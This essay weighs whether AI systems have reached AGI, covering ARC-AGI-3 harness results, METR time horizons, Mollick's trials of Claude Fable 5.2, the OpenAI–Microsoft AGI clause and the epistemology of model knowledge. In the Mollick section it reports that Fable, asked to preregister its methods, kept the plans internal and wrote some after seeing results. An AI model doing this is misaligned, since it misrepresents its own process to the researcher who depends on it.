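One of Todd's readers pointed out that any human standard is arbitrary until someone specifies the tools and time allowed. A mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more so with mathematical software. The model's performance also depends on these conditions, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 demonstrate.

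### Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try things out, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan moves. The games use only basic notions that everyone has, so knowledge of law or chemistry does not help. The designers record whether a player finishes and how many actions the player takes, because the number of actions indicates how much experience the player needed.

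ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model write notes and keep them throughout a game, but doesn't keep the reasoning that produced them. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when the conversation gets long.

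The gap between the two harnesses probably arose because Astra's notes left things out. The notes were very good, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but relying on them was like playing an unfamiliar board game when you forget your thoughts after every turn and can consult only what you wrote down. If you wrote nothing about the blue tile on turn 3 because you did not realise it would matter, you must discover it again on turn 20.

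| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort the comparison is 62.7% with 98.6%, so nearly all of the difference remains. Extra reasoning matters a great deal when the model keeps losing its earlier reasoning and hardly at all when it does not. (The Standard score is higher with no reasoning than with low effort, which is odd and which ARC Prize does not explain.)

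According to Live Science, OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% in an early draft and 99.9% on the published page, and two Stanford researchers took shifting figures of this kind as a sign of hunting for the best result. Both numbers match settings in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher one, which would be selective reporting but not a change in what the model did.

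There are reasons to count either score. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and only that harness is the same for all companies. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers use and to the conditions of the people in ARC Prize's trials, who kept their memories between moves. Burnell and colleagues, who want to test whole systems, would have reason to prefer it. A change in the surrounding software removed most of an apparent gap in ability, which gives some support to the reply that Todd rejected.

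The comparison with people is unusually good for an AI benchmark. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra therefore outperformed the typical successful player, not just the typical participant. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency, and acknowledges that they did not.

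A run that is efficient in actions can still be expensive. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity equivalent of their brain activity was worth less than a tenth of a cent per game. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it matters which resource is used to measure efficiency.

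ARC Prize said "we are not claiming that it is AGI" for two reasons. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks, and ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Toby Walsh similarly said in Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, not the rest of human intelligence. Critics can no longer say that models are worse than ordinary people at working out small, unfamiliar worlds, so their remaining objection concerns larger, messier ones.

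### Astra against other proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and began by stating that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. The comparison shows that nobody has tried many of these tests on Astra, and a high score in mathematics does not show that it would pass them. The results listed for Astra on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test come from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test asks whether a system can originate something that its designers cannot account for through its design. The list also includes Nilsson's employment test and tests for robots, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.

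The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the claims by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it, so the proof is not evidence that Astra can make such discoveries.

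Astra's scores are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers system administration and software engineering, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business processes that run across several programs. According to Live Science, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra no better overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Most of these results don't compare Astra with people, so 41.4% on AutomationBench might be far below or far above what an office worker would score under the same conditions.

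The society includes one test that Gary Marcus raised himself when he answered Huang. It comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. In paraphrase, the ten tasks are:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
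3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays that deserve an Oscar, on the same condition.
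9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also on that condition.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage treated success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The bet has a year left to run, and there is no settled count of the tasks met so far. Numbers 4 and 10 are the strongest candidates. ARC-AGI-3 is close to number 4, though its games are much smaller than commercial video games. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is an impressive instance of number 10, but the task covers arbitrary proofs, and one proof that still awaits independent scrutiny is not enough. For number 5, OpenAI's announcement quotes a legal software company that praises Astra for approaching documents as a discerning lawyer would. A business partner's testimonial is weak evidence, especially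 when invented cases are easy to count.

Tasks 7, 8 and 9 require prize-winning quality, and a system must complete at least one of them to score eight, because there are only seven other tasks. Very few people could do that, so Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair if the bet is treated as a definition of human-level ability, but it does not excuse failure on the first six tasks, several of which a careful graduate could do, given time.

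### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, chose a much less demanding standard in his newsletter One Useful Thing (November 2026). He asked whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. After early access to Claude Fable 5.2, he concluded that it was "almost" AGI, or what he calls jagged AGI.

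Fable did some of the tasks very well. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, which he knew of no public instructions for doing. Fable studied the keyboard's software until it could operate the lights, knob and joystick, then wrote six playable games at the first attempt. Its shortcomings were clearer in his other trials.

Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before launch, partly because he worried that the business would take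 customers' money and fail to deliver. The trial therefore shows that Fable can plan a business but not whether it can run one, which was Cotra's original complaint about the vending machine.

Another task was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched the 35 major works on the reading list and built a website with a section on each. Mollick checked the work with help from other AI systems and found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them unprompted.

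Fable then wrote an original research paper on company registration fees. It found that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same proportion when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick judged the work better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister its methods, which means publishing them before seeing results, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in.

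Mollick says that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, and most of his examples concern taste, editing and judgement. The preregistration is an exception, because Fable did not do what he asked. His evidence is informal. He chose the tasks and graded most of them himself. He gave no human expert the same brief prompts, and a freelance designer who received one sentence of instruction might also have produced a joyless website. He admits that he sometimes couldn't tell whether the model was weak or he had failed to say what he wanted.

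METR has since found a similar weakness in more formal tests. In November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on what public models can do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies train models heavily on problems where a computer can check the answer, so weaker performance on other problems is not surprising.

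Newer models do not necessarily close this gap. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz gives his impression, rather than a measurement, that Astra's successor has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR is best known for measuring how long a task models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in a large set, most of them in software. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates success to length. One way to write the curve is

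p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and s describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025) gives METR's estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix s at about 0.58 and determine the rest of the curve.

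| Success rate | Length of task, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations from the formula, not METR measurements, and the final one should not be taken literally. Still, they show why it was accurate to say both that one model could do five-hour tasks and that it could not reliably do half-hour tasks.

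Whether a model's success rate is good enough depends on the use. According to a discussion at Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), 50% success is transformative for a researcher who can run the model, keep the good results and discard the rest, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. A success rate alone does not show that a model is below human level, since people also fail at some long tasks.

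The newest reported task lengths are longer but less certain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in METR's November update Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figure is usually the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so Astra is probably not reliable on week-long tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing about 4 hours at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

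Long horizons are difficult to measure because the best models fail few of the available tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In the January version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the others. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), objects more fundamentally that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR had itself listed these differences from real-world tasks, and its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks.

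OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

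Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A rough check supports the OpenAI figure. If 3 and 6 hours are used to represent OpenAI's two ranges, the formula above gives 50% success on tasks of around 2 hours 20 minutes and 80% on tasks of around 17 minutes. Both times are far shorter than METR's tests suggest.

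Naam finds that estimates based on METR's method are 33 times longer than the real figure at OpenAI. Part of this difference comes from which people the agents are compared with. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular area may be as much as ten times faster, which would reduce the difference to about threefold. The agents therefore look like capable generalists on tidy tasks but much less impressive beside some of the world's leading AI researchers on their own projects, and "human performance" could refer to either group.

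### Learning that lasts

Todd and Cotra both regard lasting learning as a central gap. The numbers inside a model's network normally do not change during use. What the model learns during a session is held in its context, the text it is working with. When the context fills up or the session ends, the model loses whatever the harness has not saved. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories.

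Harnesses now save notes, search old conversations and condense long ones. This is like an office that hires a new clerk every morning and leaves a thick file on the desk. The clerk could learn from the file which landlords send forged tenancy agreements, but would less easily pick up the feel for a suspicious form that a permanent clerk develops over a year, because nobody knows how to write that down. Whether notes are an adequate substitute depends on how well the work gets done, and a good enough file might be all that most jobs require. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score better on memory once it had a suitable harness.

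ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a single game. Astra's weaker results with the Standard harness show that relying on selected notes can hurt performance even over that short span, and its near-perfect results with the Provider Adapter show that better software can prevent this. These results don't establish how well a system would learn over months, when the record is thousands of times longer and the system has to apply one day's lesson to a different kind of case the next. A direct test would give a model and a newly hired person the same job for half a year, with the same corrections from the same supervisor, and compare how far each one's error rate fell.

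## The case against the term, and who gains from declaring AGI

Even a clear result from such a test might not settle whether the system was AGI. Some people think the question has no single answer, because the term covers several achievements that a system can reach years apart.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term worked well in the early 2000s, when AI systems filtered spam or read zip codes and every definition of AGI was a long way off. People could use it broadly to mean something much more capable. It also seemed possible that AI would progress smoothly, from preschooler to high schooler to PhD graduate, and meet all the definitions at about the same time.

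Progress has been uneven, and today's best systems meet some definitions of AGI while falling well short of others. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. The term is like a direction to a region with vague borders. "Drive to the Midlands" is a good direction from London, but it stops being useful somewhere around Northampton, where two passengers can agree exactly where the car is and still disagree about whether they have arrived.

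Toner would have retired the term in 2022, when ChatGPT was general in an obvious sense but below human level in most ways. She imagines three people using "AGI" today. One means OpenAI's older model o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. If all three said that AGI would arrive by 2030, they would seem to agree but be making three unrelated predictions.

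### Whether anything has general intelligence

While Toner thinks the term refers to too many things, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it refers to nothing and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children's minds change so fast that they learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. Gopnik expects similar limits in machines.

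Her example shows that no mind can be best at everything, which Goertzel had conceded when he made generality a matter of degree. It doesn't rule out some minds being broader than others. A four-year-old and a forty-year-old have different strengths, but both can handle far more kinds of situations than a spam filter.

The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan makes a related objection in the same article. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor called g. Lupyan disputes that explanation and thinks IQ tests largely measure what a culture values and teaches. Teenagers who pass calculus can do something that was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but they are not necessarily more intelligent. If he is right, the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which they built on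 the theory behind IQ tests, means less than it appears to, though the ten separate scores could still be informative.

### Vague terms and their replacements

A vague term can still have clear cases. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about general intelligence. Toner accepts that many useful concepts, including love and justice, are fuzzy, so she doesn't object to the term for its vagueness alone.

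Clear cases don't help with a system that falls between them, which is where she places current models. Two people who argue over whether a man is bald can count his hairs and find that they disagree only about where to draw the line, but people who argue over AGI also disagree about which criterion to use. They might care about the number of tasks, the speed of learning, the value of the work or the process behind the answers, and more data about one of these will not persuade someone who cares about another.

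Toner suggests that people say directly what they expect to happen. For those who use "AGI" to predict a sudden change in how the world works, she lists four milestones that might cause one. The last column of the table below adds difficulties she does not discuss.

| Milestone | Possible consequence, according to Toner | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | An intelligence explosion, with AI rapidly improving AI | Whether people may still choose the research goals |
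| AI as adaptable as humans | Massive, irrecoverable job loss | Which humans, and how much time the AI gets to adapt |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that could dispense with people | Fairly little, since its power stations and chip factories would either keep running or not |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | A radical change in how people should treat AI | How anyone would find out |

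Automated research has the advantage that people can already measure progress towards it. OpenAI, for example, reports how many research tasks of a given length its agents complete. The consciousness milestone would probably cause even more disagreement than AGI does.

Other people say "AGI" only to mean that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests that they say that directly or use "superintelligence", which is also fuzzy but remains useful because it describes something still far enough away. One of her readers doubts the term will stay useful, because misleading definitions of it have already begun to appear.

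Milestones are more useful to forecasters than to people who need a single term for a legal document. In *Scientific American*, the computer scientist Pei Wang says that nobody could write a regulation to fit every definition of AGI. A drafter can choose one definition, as legislators choose an age for adulthood. OpenAI and Microsoft chose one for a contract, and then had to decide who would apply it.

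### How the definition came to carry money

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from July 2019, when OpenAI announced an investment from Microsoft and said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The trial did not test that definition. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late.

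VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, from November 2023, quotes OpenAI's website as saying that Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology, and that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would determine when the company had reached AGI. The six members were Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, including Toner. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle. He warned that Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

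A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. The Information, quoted by Willison, reported in December 2024 that AGI required systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. It based this on documents OpenAI had given investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the charter's standard, so a system would have had to meet both. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

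The threshold measured commercial prospects as much as intelligence. If the price of computing fell by half, the same model could become far more profitable without becoming more intelligent. And because the reported condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, someone would have had to judge whether a profit forecast was credible.

Each company had reason to worry about the other's judgement. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that some Microsoft executives had always considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft accepted it in 2019 because the company was so far behind on AI. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer, though programming is only a small part of "most economically valuable work".

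On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In the announcement, they did not name the panel's members or describe a test for it to use. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. They amended the agreement again on 27 April.

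| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
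| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

The revenue share, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20%, gives a sense of how much the panel's decision could have been worth. With a hypothetical revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $10 billion annually. If the panel had confirmed AGI at the end of 2028 instead of the end of 2030, OpenAI would have saved about $20 billion, ignoring complications such as the timing of payments, whereas under the April terms the same decision would save it nothing.

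The April announcement, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft both published, does not mention AGI. It says the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this in September, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI.

### What Brockman and Huang said

*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's account of a press briefing before the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked about a formal declaration, he said the term no longer carried a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Information Age also reports his prediction that people would look back in a couple of years and date the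 creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

These are hedged statements about how people might feel now or judge later. Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and its skill at operating a computer, but he did not say what result would have shown that Astra was not AGI. Altman had recently said on a podcast that the term was poorly defined and called it an "irrelevant marketing term." Siegler concludes that Brockman was using it for marketing.

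Huang's claim was shorter and had no hedges. On 6 September he posted on the social network X that "AGI has arrived", referring to Astra. Expansión reports that he gave no specific definition or additional evidence. Gary Marcus replied within hours, calling the claim an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted by Forrester).

Both men stood to gain. OpenAI was launching a product, and Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, sells the kind of chips that companies use to train such models. Siegler quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that Astra's training used more than 100,000 of these chips at a single site. Public belief that AGI exists, and that it took that much hardware, helps Nvidia sell chips.

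### The interests of critics and advisers

People who deny that AGI has arrived have interests too. Marcus's reputation as a critic of language models depends partly on their limits remaining visible, and his bet with Miles Brundage gives him a further stake. ARC Prize designs tests meant to be hard for AI, and it would have less to do if it announced that AGI had arrived. These interests don't prove bad faith, and ARC Prize did publish the efficiency result that contradicted its own expectations.

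Advisory firms have something to sell when clients think the world has changed. Forrester, which sells research and advice to businesses, declared in September that AGI was here but "just barely competent". Unlike Brockman and Huang, it had written down its criteria a year earlier, in an August 2025 report that defined AGI as software that can act autonomously in pursuit of goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. The report predicted four stages (competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent), with the first arriving between 2026 and 2030.

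Forrester's case for Astra goes through the three abilities:

- **Building tools.** Astra wrote its own program libraries in the middle of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, which Forrester considers more than the first stage requires.
- **Learning.** Astra refined its play during a game, but what it learned disappeared when the run ended. Forrester judges that this barely passes.
- **Collaborating.** Models can clarify a goal by asking questions, though unreliably. They don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a colleague's preferences over months, and Forrester calls this the "thin leg" of its case.

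Forrester itself says that Astra is barely over the threshold on two of the three. The requirements for the first stage also fit poorly with the definition. A system qualifies as "competent" if it works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which sounds more like narrow AI than like software that acts autonomously across domains. DeepMind's "Competent AGI" has nearly the same name but requires much more breadth, so a client who knows one scale could easily misread the other.

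Forrester's claim can be checked against a definition set in advance. But Forrester chose that definition, judged whether it had been met, and ended the announcement by offering clients guidance sessions. It said the first stage had arrived a year earlier than anyone had thought remotely possible, although its own forecast had included 2026.

### AGI in securities filings

Companies have been more cautious in formal documents. The Motley Fool, an investment advice company, counted mentions of AGI, "superintelligence" and similar terms in filings to the US securities regulator from January 2023 to 14 October 2026 (Caporal, *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*). It included only mentions where a company was discussing its own business, such as its risks, products, spending or contracts.

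Twenty-nine companies had used such language, 21 of them for the first time after June 2025. Fourteen described AGI as part of their strategy or as an opportunity, and six as a risk. Only nine of the 29 had used it in an annual or quarterly report, and the rest only in press releases or share-offering documents. Of 515 large companies, 437 mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta mentioned AGI or superintelligence. Some mentions are just quotations, such as OpenAI's standard description of its mission, which appeared in a press release filed by Amazon and another filed by the chipmaker AMD.

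Nvidia published 15 annual and quarterly reports between 2023 and Huang's social media post, and none mentions AGI. The term was therefore not a regular part of Nvidia's reporting before the post. The next report was not due until November, so the lack of any mention doesn't show that Nvidia was unwilling to tell investors what Huang said on social media, nor does it show what Nvidia thought of Astra.

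### What interests can and cannot explain

People's interests explain quite well when they make claims about AGI and which definitions they choose. A company launching a model tends to prefer a definition the model meets, and critics tend to prefer one it fails. Interests also help explain why Microsoft wanted someone other than OpenAI to confirm a declaration of AGI.

The timing of Brockman's statement is harder to explain this way. OpenAI had the strongest financial reason to declare AGI while the clause was in force, yet Brockman made his statement more than four months after it ended. Perhaps no earlier model seemed good enough. The end of the clause may also have made the claim easier to make, since OpenAI could now call a model AGI without starting a dispute with its largest partner. The public record fits either explanation.

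A person's claim is weaker evidence when they have a motive to make it. If a chief executive is equally likely to announce AGI whether or not it has arrived, the announcement is not evidence that it has. The same applies to a critic who would have denied the claim regardless.

But a motive doesn't change evidence that other people can check. Brockman had every reason to mention Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize had run the test itself. Marcus has reasons to hope that models keep inventing facts, but anyone can ask a model to write a hundred biographies and count the invented facts.

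## Do current models know what they state?

Whether a model knows the facts it gets right depends on what knowing requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Counting the facts it invents in a hundred biographies would show how often it is wrong, but wouldn't settle whether it knows the rest.

### What knowing requires

The standard theory is that knowledge is justified true belief. The clerk knows that the residence period is six months only if it is six months, the clerk believes that it is, and the clerk has good grounds for the belief, such as having read the regulation. A clerk who correctly guesses six months doesn't know it, because a guess has no grounds. A clerk who carefully reads a forged regulation that says nine months has grounds for believing it, but doesn't know it because the belief is false.

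In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that these conditions are not enough. Suppose the office handbook was printed when the period was twelve months, but a misprint gave it as six, and the council has since cut the period to six. A clerk who looks it up has a true belief and good reason to trust the handbook. Most people would still hesitate to say that the clerk knows the period, because the misprint only happens to match the new rule.

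According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process or could defend it. Most people recognise their friends' faces without understanding how, and on this theory they know whom they are looking at. The handbook case is awkward for reliabilists because consulting official handbooks is usually reliable but consulting this one is not, and the theory does not specify which description of the process to use.

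Ernest Sosa divides knowledge into two grades. Animal knowledge is roughly what Goldman describes, true belief from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge also requires the knower to be aware that the source is reliable. A small child who recognises her mother's voice on the telephone has animal knowledge of who is calling. Her father has reflective knowledge if he recognises the voice and also knows that the line is clear and that he has rarely mistaken that voice.

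### A correct answer under each theory

A model that answers "Neil Armstrong" when asked who first walked on the Moon has given a true answer, but people disagree about whether a model can believe anything. If a belief is a stable tendency to assert something and draw conclusions from it, a model that gives this answer however the question is worded, and infers that Yuri Gagarin was not the first, has something that functions as a belief. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will probably say the model has no beliefs. On that view, it knows nothing under any of these theories, however many questions it answers correctly.

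The other dispute is about whether a model has grounds for what it states. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) use Murray Shanahan's Armstrong question to argue that a model produces the most likely continuation of the text, given the statistics of its training data, without looking up the Moon landing or reasoning about it. They accept that it "knows" many facts in a statistical sense, but point out that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

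The astrology example is a weaker objection than it seems. A person educated only in astrology would also give astrological answers, but this doesn't show that people who studied astronomy know nothing about planets. Almost everyone who believes that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon believes it because they read or heard it. Whether such a belief counts as knowledge depends on whether the material was mostly true and whether the learner retained it accurately.

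A reliabilist would agree, but would then need to say which process to assess, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. "Answering factual questions" covers both the Moon landing and the birthday of a minor official, and a model might be right almost every time about one kind of fact and almost never about the other. It is sensible here to describe the process narrowly, so that a model can know famous facts without knowing obscure ones, even when it gets an obscure one right.

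Hila's *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (manuscript dated November 2024, online December 2025) applies Sosa's division between animal and reflective knowledge. Hila grants that neural networks have something like animal knowledge, because they generalise from data and reliably pass on information that people have already justified. But Hila argues that they lack access to ground truth, since people control the samples they learn from and the models cannot evaluate evidence. Hila argues that they also lack reflective knowledge. Someone who has followed the proof that transfinite numbers exist can explain why the conclusion holds, whereas a model, in Hila's view, has no access to the reasons that make its knowledge well founded. Hila calls reflective knowledge the hallmark of general intelligence, so if the argument is right, it counts against calling these systems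 AGI.

Later events have weakened part of Hila's argument. Hila says that models only transmit what people have already established, but nobody had established the main step in the solution to Erdős Problem #1196 when ChatGPT produced it. Hila could reply that the step became knowledge only once mathematicians had validated it. But a student who found the same step would know it before anyone else checked, so Hila would have to assume that the model had no access to its own reasons.

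The reflective standard is also demanding for people. Hila accepts that individuals can fully justify only a fraction of what they believe, since commuters rely on engineers, who rely on equations. In Hila's view, people have a duty to meet the standard in their own field, and in other fields they should judge how reliable their sources are. A fair test would therefore hold a model that drafts contracts to the standard we set for a lawyer, rather than require it to justify everything it can recite.

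Whether current models know what they state is partly measurable, because a system with some awareness of its own reliability should answer where it is reliable and say "I don't know" elsewhere.

### Why training leaves errors on rare facts

Models have often given answers they didn't know to be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

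Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that pretraining tends to produce errors even if every statement in the training text is true. The proof relates writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training text and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability, and a tester can count the statement as "valid" if the probability is above a fixed threshold. The result is

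error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where the symbols have these meanings:

- The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- m is the share of the recognition test that it gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid answers to a question, and |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

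For a birthday, |V| is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and |E| is 364, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. A model that gets 10% of the recognition test wrong will therefore produce errors at a rate of at least 19% minus δ. Pretraining usually makes δ small, because if a model gave too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements.

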